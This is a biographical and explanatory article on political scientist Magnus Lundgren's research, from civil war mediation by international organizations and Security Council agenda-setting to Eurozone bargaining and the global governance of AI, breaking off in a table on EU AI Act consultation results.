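# Magnus Lundgren: from research on international organizations to the global governance of AI

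## Education, United Nations work and doctoral research, 2000 to 2014

Magnus Lundgren is a Swedish political scientist at the University of Gothenburg who studies international organizations, multilateral negotiations and the resolution of armed conflicts. He appears in debates on AI governance because since 2021 he has applied the questions from that research to AI: whose interests shape international rules, who gets their way when states negotiate them, and how each party can check that the others follow them.

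### Studies and United Nations posts

Lundgren once expected to become an engineer and studied pre-engineering chemistry in high school, he recalled in the University of Gothenburg interview *Magnus Lundgren, Senior Lecturer*. He became interested in international politics in his late teens. As he saw more of the world, he began to think about inequality and power, which, together with an interest in history, led him to political science. He also dreamed of working for the United Nations (UN) and thought political science was the best preparation for it, though he now leaves open whether he was right.

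According to his curriculum vitae, Lundgren did his military service in 1996–1997 as a specialist in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He then took a bachelor's degree (2000–2003) and a master's degree (2003–2004) in political science at Uppsala University. In the first half of 2004 he was an associate attaché, a junior diplomatic post, at Sweden's permanent mission to the UN in New York. He spent a few months at the UN Association of Sweden in 2005. That year the European University Institute offered him a doctoral grant, which he declined.

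He went to Harvard instead for a Master in Public Policy (2005–2007), funded by a Fulbright scholarship and several Swedish ones. In the summer of 2006 he worked as an analyst at the UN's disarmament office in New York, and he also published a short Swedish work on nuclear terrorism that year. In his second year he was a teaching assistant for the introductory international relations course taught by Joseph Nye, who coined the term "soft power".

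From 2007 to 2010 Lundgren was a policy adviser in Dhaka, Bangladesh, in the office of the UN resident coordinator, who leads the UN's work in the country. He worked on political affairs and support for democracy. While there, he continued to write for general readers and reviewed four books on Bangladesh for a New Delhi magazine. He then left the UN and applied to the doctoral programme at Stockholm University, turning down a studentship at the London School of Economics.

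### International organizations and mediation

The UN is an international organization (IO), a body that states set up with its own rules and usually its own staff. The European Union and the African Union are also IOs. States increasingly rely on IOs because many of their problems cross borders, according to *The Performance of International Organizations*, Stockholm University's description of a research project on why some IOs perform better than others.

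IOs are part of global governance, or rule-making beyond the single state, whether regional or worldwide. States and non-state actors also take part. Non-state actors are organizations that no government funds, directs or runs, such as companies, unions, NGOs and research institutes. The political scientist Jonas Tallberg, later a frequent co-author of Lundgren's, argued in a 2023 report for the Swedish think tank SNS that IOs gained resources and influence from about 1950 to 2010, and that this growth has since stopped and in some cases reversed.

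IOs use that influence to mediate, among other things. In mediation, a third party helps the sides in a conflict who are trying to reach an agreement. The mediator does not use force and, unlike a judge, cannot impose a result. In *Patterns of Peacemaking*, Svensson and Lundgren (2015) name states, organizations, groups and individuals as mediators. They report that mediation makes a peaceful settlement more likely in the short term, although many conflicts still have no mediator.

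Mediation in civil wars spread late. Only eight percent of Cold War conflicts ended in a peace agreement, according to a paper by Tombe, Berlin and Sisk (2025) for the United States Institute of Peace. There were more attempts at mediation in the early 1990s than from 1945 to 1990. Between 1991 and 1994, at least seven major conflicts, including those in El Salvador and Cambodia, ended in comprehensive agreements, many of which IOs helped to mediate.

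### The question of the doctorate

By 2010, international organizations (IOs) had a mixed record of mediating in civil wars. Early in his doctorate, Lundgren observed in a project description, *Civil War Resolution by International Organizations*, that mediation was reaching more and more conflicts but failed far more often than it succeeded. His example was the African Union's attempt to broker an agreement in Libya. He wrote that much of the existing evidence on what works was anecdotal and did not show how IOs in particular perform in civil wars.

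He started from bargaining theory, which treats a war as a negotiation between two sides who would both avoid losses by settling. Suppose a government and a rebel movement are fighting over something worth 100 points, and each will lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. The government puts its chance of winning everything at 80 percent, so it expects 70 points from fighting on and will accept no less in a deal. The rebels put their chance at 50 percent and want at least 40. The two demands add up to 110, so no division of the 100 points can meet both.

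At least one side must be overestimating its chances, since the two estimates add up to more than 100 percent. A mediator who knows the military situation, and whom both sides believe, might persuade them to agree on 65 percent for the government and 35 for the rebels. Their minimum demands then fall to 55 and 25 points, and any deal that gives the government between 55 and 75 points is better for both than war. A mediator can also change the payoffs without changing the estimates. If trade or aid worth 6 points to each side depends on signing a deal, the original demands drop to 64 and 34, which total just under the 100 points available.

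Neither step solves the commitment problem, which is that rebels who lay down their arms may then have no way to make the government keep its promises.

Lundgren planned to focus on information. According to the theory, information from a mediator helps only if it is relevant and credible. He proposed to measure relevance by the mediator's information resources, and credibility by the mediator's relationship with the warring party. He planned to start with a statistical overview and then do case studies in the field. Lundgren lists a grant for field research in Lebanon and Syria in 2011, and research visits to Stanford in 2013 and the University of Wisconsin in 2014.

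The thesis he completed in 2014, *International organizations as peacemakers*, had a broader subject than the early plan. Its subtitle refers to the "evolution and effectiveness of intergovernmental instruments to end civil war", of which mediation is only one. According to the abstract in Dissertations.se, a catalogue of Swedish theses, Lundgren examined which features make IOs effective peacemakers in modern civil wars. The thesis consists of four self-contained essays, the first of which presents a new dataset on the design of 21 IOs between 1945 and 2010.

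### Measuring what an organization can do

Two years later, Lundgren (2016) published a dataset with the same coverage in a journal article, *Conflict management capabilities of peace-brokering international organizations, 1945–2010*. The article defines a peace-brokering organization as one with standing capabilities to intervene in conflicts. Lundgren recorded 14 institutional variables for each organization and year, grouped around mediation, economic sanctions and peacekeeping. He also included information on membership, how power is distributed and other security-related features.

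An imaginary regional organization, not taken from the dataset, can illustrate this kind of coding. Its founding treaty of 1970 allows it to mediate. In the early 1990s its members give it the power to impose sanctions, and ten years later they add a mediation support unit and a standby military force.

| Year | May mediate | Mediation support unit | May impose sanctions | Standby force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
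| 1975 | yes | no | no | no |
| 1995 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2005 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The full record would have 41 rows, one for each year from 1970 to 2010. If the organization mediated in a civil war in 1995, a researcher would match that attempt with the 1995 row, because the support unit and the standby force did not yet exist. The outcome of the mediation has to come from another source, such as the Civil Wars Mediation dataset, which DeRouen, Bercovitch and Pospieszna compiled for the years 1946 to 2004 and presented in *Introducing the Civil Wars Mediation (CWM) dataset*.

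Adding the columns together would give the organization a score of two in 1995, the same as a different organization with a mediation mandate and a standby force but no sanctions. If one of them ended more wars than the other, the score would not account for the difference. Lundgren made the case for separate measures by using his own data to re-run an earlier study of how IOs settle disputes. His descriptive results show that IOs differ considerably in their mandates and capabilities, and in how fast these change.

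In 2017 he returned to the question of effectiveness with an article in the *Review of International Organizations*, listed on his University of Gothenburg page as *Which type of international organizations can settle civil wars?* Such data are most useful for comparing types of organization. The UN and the African Union differ in so many ways that comparing only those two could not show which difference matters.

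Collecting this kind of data is slow. Lundgren told the University of Gothenburg that he most enjoys his job when he runs the first analyses of a new dataset and finds out, often within minutes, "whether you have gold or not".

### Bias and trade

Explanations based on institutional design leave out what member states want. Lundgren studied these preferences with Isak Svensson, a peace researcher whose dissertation had also treated mediation as bargaining. Scholars had long argued over whether a mediator should be impartial and how much pressure it needs to apply, but they had mostly studied states as mediators. *Leanings and Dealings* (Lundgren and Svensson 2014) examined every case of civil war mediation by an international organization from 1975 to 2004.

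Lundgren and Svensson looked for bias in international organizations (IOs) by examining the support that member states gave to the warring sides, because an IO has no obvious favourite in a war but its members may. They found that IOs whose members supported both sides did better than IOs whose members stayed out of the conflict. IOs with significant trade leverage were also more likely to succeed. They concluded that IOs are rarely neutral towards the combatants and that member states' interests affect the outcome.

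The first result does not fit well with the view of the mediator as a disinterested outsider, but it does not imply that favouritism helps, since the organizations that did well had ties to both sides. Menninga (2023) later reached a broadly similar conclusion in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, a study of mediation attempts between 1989 and 2005. It found that balanced mediation makes an agreement more likely, and that the strength of this effect depends on how many mediators take part.

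The finding on trade fits the bargaining example, in which an outside benefit closed the gap between the two demands. Leverage can also come from membership itself. The political scientist Jaroslav Tir told CU Boulder (2025) that leverage over members, rather than size, sets IOs apart in his research. Syria under the Assad regime belonged to few organizations with such leverage, and he thinks this left outsiders with little to offer when the civil war began.

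Mediators can also draw on legitimacy, which a list of their formal powers would not show. Duursma (2020), in *African Solutions to African Challenges*, finds that legitimacy can complement or even replace material pressure, so a regional mediator with few material means may still secure peace.

### Why success rates mislead

The larger difficulty is that mediators do not enter wars at random. A speaker whose talk appears in a paper from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) compared this to judging a hospital against a student health centre. More people die at the hospital, but that does not mean it is worse at curing disease.

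An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. One organization mediates in 80 hard wars and 20 easy ones. It settles 25 percent of the hard wars and 75 percent of the easy ones, or 35 of 100. A second mediates in 20 hard wars and 80 easy ones. It settles 20 percent of the hard wars and 70 percent of the easy ones, or 60 of 100. The first organization has a higher success rate in both kinds of war, but a much lower rate overall because it takes on more hard wars.

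There is evidence of this kind of selection. Svensson's dissertation, *Elusive Peacemakers*, argued that accepting a mediator has drawbacks for a government, while offering to mediate has fairly few for an outsider. He inferred that mediation should be most common where a negotiated settlement is least likely, and his tests supported this. *Luxory of Choice*, from a later project of his, asked whether states leave the difficult conflicts to the UN, which might explain why an organization with its authority and experience has an unimpressive record as a mediator.

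Researchers can correct for part of this by comparing wars that are alike in length, intensity or cause. In *Dispute or Mediator* (2014), Pospieszna and Schneider distinguish between the decision to mediate, the choice of mediator and the mediator's strategy, all of which the character of the conflict can influence. No dataset has a good record of how ready the leaders on each side already were to settle, and that may determine both whether they let a mediator in and whether the talks succeed.

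The same doubt applies to the results on bias and trade, because states may support both sides, or trade heavily with a country, in wars that were easier to end anyway. The dataset on capabilities covers 21 organizations over 66 years, which gives at most 1,386 yearly rows. Because an organization changes little from one year to the next, these rows contain far less information than the same number of independent observations would.

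Other scholars' findings on mediation by international organizations also conflicted. Lundgren (2019) reviewed them and found some claims that it shortens civil wars and others that it has no discernible effect or leads to fragile settlements. By then he had turned to a single war, in Syria, to trace how mediation produces its effects.

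## Research on mediation, the Security Council and international organizations, 2014 to 2021

Lundgren studied the Syrian war at Stockholm University, where he stayed after his doctorate as a postdoctoral researcher (2014–2017) and then as a researcher (2017–2021). In 2020 he became a docent, a Swedish academic rank above the doctorate, usually translated as associate professor. He also lists a part-time post from 2015 to 2023 as deputy director of the Centre for Multilateral Negotiations in Hamburg. In those years he wrote about the practical side of negotiating. He and Kai Monheim wrote a report on negotiation management for the German government before the 2016 UN climate conference, and they wrote another with John Odell for Argentina before a meeting of trade ministers in 2017. In 2021 he published a book on the 2015 climate treaty, *Negotiating the Paris Agreement: The Insider Stories*,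 with Henrik Jepsen, Monheim and Hayley Walker.

His research from this period deals partly with armed conflict and partly with how international organizations make policy. Some of the projects led to articles only after he moved to the University of Gothenburg in 2021.

### Two attempts to stop the war in Syria

Researchers had already found that certain features of IOs correlate with success in ending wars, but not whether or how those features cause it. Lundgren (2019), in *Causal mechanisms in civil war mediation*, looked for the causal steps by comparing two interventions in the same war. The Arab League mediated from June 2011 to January 2012. The UN then took over until August 2012, with its former secretary-general Kofi Annan as mediator. Both proposed a ceasefire and sent monitors. Because they intervened in the same country within little more than a year, many of the factors that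 make some wars harder to settle than others stayed constant.

Lundgren used 21 interviews with officials of international organizations, diplomats and regional experts, as well as public and leaked documents. He took daily death counts from NGOs that favoured the opposition. Their bias would distort a comparison over time only if the bias itself changed, which he thought unlikely.

Mediators from the Arab League and the UN tried to correct the Syrian government's estimate of what it could gain by fighting, as bargaining theory would suggest. The UN was better equipped to do this. It had a mediation support unit, a large political department and offices inside Syria, while the League had no office there and little capacity for political analysis. Lundgren linked this difference to the League's mistakes. The League met the opposition only after drafting its plan, which was an agreement between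 the League and the government, although the fighting was between the government and the rebels. The UN assigned a separate team to the opposition, and Annan sought support from Russia, China and Iran.

The monitors were meant to ease the commitment problem by making violations visible. The League's mission of 166 people patrolled from a single site and relied on Syrian forces for logistics. Many of its members lacked basic equipment, and some had no relevant experience. The UN's 300 observers worked from seven sites, reported on breaches every week and brokered local truces.

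| Organization | Deaths per day, month before | Deaths per day, first month of monitoring or ceasefire | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab League | 36.1 | 34.7 | −4% |
| UN | 83.1 | 36.6 | −56% |

A fall from one month to the next may be chance, so Lundgren projected the earlier trend forward and compared it with the actual deaths. He could not distinguish the League's effect from zero. In the UN's first month, 73 to 86 fewer people died each day than projected, depending on the statistical model. This is more than the fall in the table because the projection assumed violence would keep rising. By the third month the ceasefire had collapsed, and 101 people were dying each day.

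Both interventions ended when member states fell out. Qatar and Saudi Arabia withdrew their money and staff from the League's mission in January 2012, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council united behind Annan only briefly. Lundgren concluded that an intervention needs both strong capabilities and lasting agreement among members to succeed. Two failures cannot establish that, and he acknowledged that his cases do not strictly allow conclusions about full and durable settlements. The cases also cannot separate the value of good mediators from that of good monitors, since the UN had the advantage in both.

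The UN also mediated after the League, so it may have learned from the League's mistakes. Lundgren judged this influence marginal, because the UN used its own networks and the Syrian government had grown more suspicious of mediators. But in the 2016 article *Mediation in Syria*, Lundgren had found considerable path dependence across the mediation efforts in this war, so the two cases are probably less independent than the comparison requires.

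### The decline of mediation

In 2015 Svensson and Lundgren described international mediation as increasingly common. Five years later, in *The surprising decline of mediation in armed conflict*, they reported that the rate of mediation had fallen since 1989. Both statements can be true, because the number of mediated wars can rise while their share of all wars falls. In a hypothetical example, if mediators worked in 10 of 20 wars one year and 12 of 40 some years later, the share would drop from 50 to 30 percent.

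The decline was surprising because more mediators were available than before. Svensson and Lundgren examined data from 1989 to 2013 and rejected the explanation that conflicts had become more fragmented or complex, according to *More Mediators, Fewer Conflicts?*, a short summary of the article. They pointed instead to Islamist armed groups and to the counterterrorism policies that followed the September 11, 2001, attacks. One such policy is proscription, in which a government or an IO lists an armed group as a terrorist organization. A mediator who then talks to the group may face legal or political risks.

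These causes are hard to separate, since many of the groups on terrorist lists are Islamist. A mediator may avoid such a group, or the group may refuse to talk, and either way the data record only a war without mediation. Lundgren, Svensson and Desirée Nilsson of Uppsala University worked on this problem in a project from 2021 to 2024. The project description, the University of Gothenburg's *Why is mediation in armed conflict declining*, again names fragmentation as a possible reason fewer warring parties want mediation, though the 2020 article had not found that it explained the decline. In 2024, Lundgren, Emma Jansson and Martin Lundqvist also published a dataset on the proscription of armed groups.

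The 2020 article does not cover wars after 2013. For the more recent period, Svensson (2026) argues in *Where have all the peace agreements gone?* that mediation has also become less effective, leading to fewer negotiations, ceasefires and peace agreements.

### Which wars the Security Council discusses

Disagreement in the Security Council had helped to end the UN's intervention in Syria, but many wars never reach the Council. Of the 84 countries that experienced armed conflict between 1989 and 2019, only 43 came up in its formal deliberations. Conflicts in Sudan were on the agenda 244 times, while the civil war in Sri Lanka, which was as long and as deadly, never was. In *Selective Attention* (2022), Lundgren and Mark Klamberg, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, asked what explains the difference.

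They built a dataset of 905 rows, one for each country and year of internal armed conflict. For each row they recorded whether any of the Council's 5,830 formal meetings had dealt with that country. They added the numbers of deaths and refugees, and measures of the country's ties to each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) through trade, arms sales and similar foreign policies. They then used a regression to estimate how much each factor changes the probability of a discussion when the others stay the same.

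Deadlier conflicts were more likely to reach the agenda. A conflict with 25 battle deaths in a year had about a 35 percent chance, compared with about 60 percent for an otherwise identical conflict with 25,000. This link was statistically significant only from 2005, when the UN adopted the "responsibility to protect", a principle that makes protecting people from mass atrocities a concern for all states. The principle may not explain the change, because civilian deaths and refugee numbers, which are closer to its purpose, had no clear effect in the same period. They did have an effect in an additional test that used the previous year's figures.

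Wars in countries that trade heavily with the United States were less likely to reach the Security Council's agenda, while wars in countries politically close to Russia were more likely to. Lundgren and Klamberg suggest that the United States can act through NATO and other allies when its own interests are at stake, whereas Russia has fewer alternatives. Trade with China made a discussion more likely, although this result was not statistically significant in one of the alternative models.

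The Council was also more likely to discuss a war when the permanent members' interests diverged. Earlier researchers had expected the reverse because they thought governments would not waste effort on an issue that was heading for deadlock. But putting a war on the agenda takes only nine of the Council's 15 votes, and no permanent member has vetoed such a step since 1959. A government can therefore take a public stand even if it expects to lose the vote on a resolution. Moving from fairly similar to fairly divergent interests raised the probability of a discussion by a modest four percentage points.

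The study's main limitation is that its data show which wars reached the agenda but not who put them there. Russia may have wanted the Council to discuss wars near its borders, or other members may have wanted to embarrass Russia. Lundgren and Klamberg accepted both readings. In 2025, they and Karin Sundström published a dataset of the explanations states give for their Council votes, which is a more direct record of what governments say they want.

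### Judging organizations by their policies

Lundgren had by then spent years collecting data on what other IOs decide. He began this work as a postdoctoral researcher with Jonas Tallberg and Thomas Sommerer, both at Stockholm University, and Theresa Squatrito, then at the University of Oslo. This began his long collaboration with Tallberg. In their project, hosted by Stockholm University, they studied whether the design of an IO affects how well it performs.

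It is hard to judge an international organization (IO) by whether it solves the problem it exists to solve, because peace or economic growth depends on so many other things that an improvement may have little to do with the organization. The success rates of mediators are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Tallberg, Sommerer, Squatrito and Lundgren (2016) proposed looking at the policies that IOs produce. The Stockholm University group distinguished five dimensions of this output, including its volume, the type of policy and the instruments used.

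The dimensions can rank organizations differently. Suppose one organization adopts 100 decisions in a year, 90 of them declarations, and another adopts 30, of which 20 are binding rules. The first adopts more decisions, but the second produces more binding law. Neither count shows whether anyone followed the decisions or benefited from them, so an organization can score well on output and still achieve little.

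In *Stability and change in international policy-making*, Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues (2016) studied the agendas of five general-purpose international organizations, using nearly 20,000 decisions from 1980 to 2015. They drew on punctuated equilibrium theory, which holds that policy agendas barely move for long periods and then shift abruptly, partly because political bodies can attend to only a few issues at once.

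In an invented example of this pattern, the share of an organization's decisions that concern security is 20, 21, 20, 19, 20, 38 and 37 percent over seven years. Five of the six yearly changes are one percentage point, and the other is 18. If the organization had adapted steadily, the share would have risen by about three points a year to reach the same level. Statisticians can detect this pattern with kurtosis, a measure that is high when most changes are tiny and a few are very large.

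In a related conference paper, *Policy punctuations in global governance*, Lundgren, Sommerer and Tallberg found high kurtosis, which indicates occasional large jumps, in all five organizations. But low numbers can exaggerate such jumps. If an organization usually makes two decisions a year on a topic, one more is a 50 percent increase. Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg (2017) published the main study in the *Review of International Organizations* and presented it as the first comparative analysis of broad patterns in IO policy-making.

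Sommerer, Squatrito, Tallberg and Lundgren (2021) then returned to institutional design, measuring performance by the yearly growth in an organization's output. They found that IOs perform better when states pool their authority, for example by using majority votes that no single state can block. Design affected performance overall, but in more complicated ways than earlier researchers had expected.

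An organization may also produce plenty of policy on the wrong problems. The same four scholars examined this possibility in 2023 in *When are International Organizations Responsive to Policy Problems?* *Selective Attention* had already found that the Security Council's attention rose with battle deaths but also depended on what the permanent members wanted. The four introduced their intergovernmental policy output dataset in a separate article in 2024.

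### Measuring who wins a negotiation

*Bargaining success in the reform of the Eurozone* (2019), by Lundgren, Bailer, Lisa Dellmuth, Tallberg and Silvana Târlea, examined which EU governments got what they wanted from the reforms they negotiated between 2010 and 2015, during the euro crisis. Journalists and scholars widely believed that Germany had dictated the result.

The researchers measured bargaining success, or how close the outcome of a negotiation is to what a party wanted at the start. Their data came from EMU Choices, a research project that recorded the positions of all 28 member states and three EU institutions. For each of 39 disputed issues, they drew a scale from 0 to 100 with opposite demands at the two ends. They placed the outcome on this scale, along with each government's position when disagreement was greatest. A government's score is 100 minus the distance between its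 position and the outcome.

One issue was whether the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had to take part in programmes of the EU's new rescue fund. Finland wanted it always to take part (100), Spain wanted to decide case by case (50) and France wanted to keep it out (0). The governments agreed that IMF involvement should be the general rule (100), so Finland scored 100, Spain 50 and France 0.

In this invented example, three governments negotiate over the size of a fund and the strictness of its conditions. They settle on 60 for the size and 30 for the conditions.

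| Government | Position on both issues | Success on size | Success on conditions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 70 | 55 |

B does best, but it may not have persuaded anyone, since it started near the middle, where compromises tend to end up. A may have had the most influence despite having the lowest average. If, without A, B and C would have met halfway at 25 on the size of the fund, then A moved the outcome by 35 points.

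In the actual negotiations, most countries had average scores between 55 and 75. Germany, France and Italy, the three largest economies in the Eurozone, were among the five least successful. A large economy did not improve a government's score. Holding a position 20 points from the average of all members lowered a government's score by about six points. Governments that shared the position of the European Commission, the EU's executive, scored about 38 points higher. This advantage was about 26 points when decisions required unanimity and about 55 under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Commission makes the proposal and a large enough majority can outvote the remaining governments.

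Lundgren and colleagues found little sign that the Commission had simply chosen positions that were likely to win. On average, its positions were no closer to the middle than those of a typical member state.

Trading seems to explain some of the even distribution. Germany, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic and Slovakia at first opposed the loan guarantees on which the rescue fund depended, but conceded completely. France and Italy then conceded on IMF involvement, which Germany, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic wanted. The researchers found large concessions that alternated between camps on 13 of the 39 issues. They inferred the trades from the pattern of wins and losses, so some may be coincidence.

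Despite its low score, Germany came first when the researchers estimated each government's influence, measured by how far it had pulled the outcome away from a simple model's prediction. Germany often took extreme positions, which forced it to concede a lot but also drew others towards it. The scores also cover only issues that governments negotiated, so they miss ideas that German resistance had kept out of the negotiations, such as joint European bonds. However, Germany was so committed to the euro that it could not credibly threaten to leave.

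Lundgren summarized the study in a 2018 London School of Economics blog post, *Germany did not dictate the outcome of the euro crisis negotiations*. A reader objected that 39 negotiations were too few to rank countries. By the reader's estimate, Germany had got its way in about 20 of them and Cyprus in about 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several negotiations might also concern the same underlying dispute. This is a good reason not to conclude that Germany did worse than Cyprus, but it doesn't undermine the main finding that nobody clearly won. A more serious problem is that the averages count every issue equally, so a government that won on the one issue it cared about and lost on three minor ones would look like a loser.

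In *State Interests and Bargaining Power in the Reform of the Eurozone* (2020), Dellmuth, Lundgren and Tallberg used the same data to draw lessons about the EU's economic recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic. Lundgren and Tallberg later returned to position scales to study AI regulation.

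## First studies of AI governance, 2021 to 2024

In 2021 Lundgren left Stockholm University and became a senior lecturer at the University of Gothenburg. The same year he and Tallberg started a research project called The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence. It ran until 2024 with SEK 6 million from WASP-HS, a Swedish research programme on AI in society. Two Wallenberg foundations launched WASP-HS in 2019 and set aside SEK 660 million for it over ten years, according to the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *12 humanities and social science projects in AI and autonomous systems*.

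### The project and its members

Tallberg received the grant in December 2020, with Lundgren as co-principal investigator. Stockholm University's profile of Johannes Geith, the project's doctoral student, names both men as the project's leaders. Lundgren was also Geith's second supervisor. The other participants were Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, who work on political philosophy, and Klamberg, with whom Lundgren had studied the Security Council.

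They wanted to know what international rules on AI were emerging, why the rules took the form they did, and what they meant for justice and democracy. According to Stockholm University's project description, *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the project focused on weapons systems, law enforcement and labour market conditions. Klamberg's article on "gig warfare" falls under weapons systems, but the articles Lundgren co-wrote deal with AI rules more generally.

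Lundgren gives no personal reason for taking up AI in his University of Gothenburg curriculum vitae or his interview with the university. In the interview he called it "a new project" alongside his work on mediation, and said that international organizations and negotiations were the common theme of his research. His long collaboration with Tallberg is probably the more direct explanation. He also continued to study mediation. The project on its decline ran in the same years with almost the same budget, SEK 5,992,000, according to his curriculum vitae. From 2022 to 2024 he also taught a doctoral course on the business and politics of AI at the Stockholm School of Economics.

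### Why AI needs rules across borders

All six members of the group wrote the project's research agenda, *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023). It gave two reasons why national rules are not enough: the companies that develop AI operate in many countries, and the effects of AI cross borders. For example, a country with lax rules may gain an advantage in developing autonomous weapons, which gives other countries a reason to relax theirs.

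An invented example shows why this is hard to stop. Two countries must each decide whether to require safety tests. If both do, each gains 3 points, and if neither does, each gains 2. If only one requires tests, it gains 1 point while the other gains 4 by getting ahead. Each country gains more by not requiring tests, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 points when they could have had 3. An agreement would help both if each trusts the other to keep it.

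Tallberg and colleagues used an inventory kept by the Council of Europe, a European human rights organization, to count initiatives on AI between 2015 and 2021. They found 166 by international organizations (IOs) and 154 by national authorities. IOs overtook national authorities as the main source of new initiatives in 2020.

The lead is small, with 166 making up 52 percent of the combined total, and it depends on what counts as an initiative. The same article mentions a database of more than 700 national AI policy initiatives kept by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Such a count also gives a declaration of principles the same weight as a binding law, a problem Lundgren knew from his work on the output of IOs. The figures show that IOs had become active on AI, but they do not show whether IOs mattered more than states.

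### The regime complex

New international rules do not always require a new treaty. Lawyers can reinterpret existing rules, for example by applying the laws of war to autonomous weapons. States can also amend an old agreement, as they did in 2015 with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic to account for automated vehicles. Tallberg and colleagues proposed five dimensions for classifying the resulting rules.

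| Dimension | Example of each | AI governance in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Many uses of AI or one | OECD principles on AI; talks on autonomous weapons | Both |
| One central institution or several | The World Trade Organization in trade; environmental governance | Several |
| Binding or non-binding | EU AI Act; UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Mostly non-binding |
| Public or private | EU AI Act; standards from the engineering association IEEE | Mostly public |
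| Military or civilian | Talks on autonomous weapons; EU AI Act | Both |

They concluded that the global governance of AI is a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping rules and institutions on one subject with no central authority. Other researchers had already used the term for AI. *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Csernatoni, 2024) also describes a fragmented regime complex that the EU must navigate.

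Research on other regime complexes suggests that existing rules will shape new rules on AI, that governments will take their proposals to whichever organization suits them best, and that the results can conflict. Suppose one government wants voluntary rules on face recognition and takes its proposal to an organization that only issues recommendations. Another government wants a ban and goes to an organization that can pass binding law. If both succeed, a company may face contradictory rules, and no higher authority can decide which applies.

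Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg later studied this regime complex in a separate article.

### Do existing theories fit?

Tallberg and colleagues argued that researchers could explain arrangements for governing AI with theories that political scientists already use for trade, security and the environment. These theories emphasize power, interests or ideas.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's binding law on AI, can be used to test explanations based on power, interests and ideas. A scholar who emphasizes power would point to the EU's large market, which gives foreign companies a reason to follow its rules. One who emphasizes interests might say that member states gain from having one law instead of 27. One who emphasizes ideas would look at the civil society organizations that campaigned for fundamental rights.

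All three explanations fit. To choose between them, researchers need a question on which the explanations predict different answers, such as whether member states with large AI industries got more of what they wanted in the negotiations. The 2023 article contains no such test because its purpose was to set a research agenda. The label "regime complex" is also fairly broad, since it fits environmental and internet governance too.

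Tallberg and colleagues expected that some theories would need adapting. Most research on how powerful states design institutions deals with a world dominated by the West, but China is a leading AI power. Theories of shared interests have to account for a technology with a few rich producers and many users. Scholars of norms may need to study informal networks of programmers, who have influenced the norms around several AI technologies.

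Michael Veale of University College London raised a more basic difficulty in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, though he was not discussing the agenda article. He argued that people too often think of AI as a model that someone has to inspect, when its effects come from how organizations use it within networks and supply chains. If he is right, much of the governance of AI already exists in rules on online platforms, data and labour, and an inventory of "AI" initiatives would miss many of them. This is a bigger problem for the count of initiatives than for theories of regime complexes, which scholars developed to deal with overlapping rules.

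His co-author Robert Gorwa added that global governance often works badly where industries have a lot at stake, and that companies can use voluntary codes to hold off legislation. The agenda article also refers to research on such "ethics washing". By 2023, the existing concepts had proved useful for describing AI governance, but nobody in the project had yet shown that the theories could explain it.

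### Justice and democracy

The agenda also has a philosophical part on how AI governance ought to work. Tallberg and colleagues chose justice and democracy as its main ideals and applied each to procedures and outcomes.

Most researchers studying justice had looked at procedures, such as whether an algorithm treats similar people alike. Even when an algorithm passes that test, automation may leave some workers without jobs or any share in the gains, which is a question of outcomes. On democracy, the group saw more need for work on procedures, including whether the people affected by AI rules have a say in making them. It is uncertain whether they do, because technology companies and private standards bodies play an important role. Erman and Furendal developed these questions in articles of their own.

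### What companies and NGOs wanted from the EU

Lundgren's part of the project was closer to his earlier research on negotiations. The agenda listed four questions about non-state actors: what they want, whether they have access to the institutions that make the rules, whether they use that access, and whether they influence the result. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) addressed the first question in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, which appeared in *Business and Politics* in 2024.

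*AI-reglering i Europeiska unionen* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2024) explains the EU AI Act to Swedish readers. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Its rules depend on the level of risk. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, in which authorities rate citizens' behaviour. High-risk systems, for example in medical diagnosis, need approval before they go on sale. Systems with limited risk, such as chatbots, only have to meet transparency requirements. Generative models have separate rules, and the law does not cover military systems.

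The data came from a public consultation that the Commission held between February and June 2020, before it drafted the law. The consultation received 1,216 replies. The researchers removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. This left 505 replies, of which 201 came from companies and business associations, 109 from NGOs, 85 from academic institutions and 110 from others.

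The last group does not quite fit a study of non-state actors, because it includes public authorities as well as trade unions. This does not affect the comparison between businesses and NGOs.

Tallberg and colleagues assumed that the main conflict over AI regulation is between promoting innovation and protecting people. Because businesses seek profit, the researchers expected them to worry less about AI than other groups (the first hypothesis) and to prefer laxer rules (the second). They also expected both differences to be larger in countries with a strong commercial AI sector (the third and fourth), because companies there have more to gain from an open European market and NGOs and unions there are more likely to have encountered the harms.

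They measured concern with six questions, which asked how important it was that AI may:

- endanger safety
- breach fundamental rights
- discriminate
- act in ways nobody can explain
- make it harder for injured people to get compensation
- be inaccurate

Respondents answered each question on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The concern index is the average of the six answers. If a business association answers 4, 5, 5, 3, 2 and 2, its index is 21 divided by 6, or 3.5. A respondent that alternates between 3 and 4 also gets 3.5, although it has no strong concerns.

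The researchers calculated a second index, for regulatory stringency, in the same way. They asked six questions about how important it was to have mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. The index is a slightly imperfect measure of stringency, because a company may think human oversight is very important and still want the law to require little of it.

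Tallberg and colleagues cited the 2019 study of the Eurozone reforms, among other work, for this way of measuring preferences. Unlike that study, the consultation study does not compare preferences with the outcome, so it shows what non-state actors wanted but not whether they got it.

### Concern and support for regulation

All groups were worried about AI and supported regulation. The average was 4.3 for concern and 4.5 for stringency.

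| Group | Concern about AI | Regulatory stringency |
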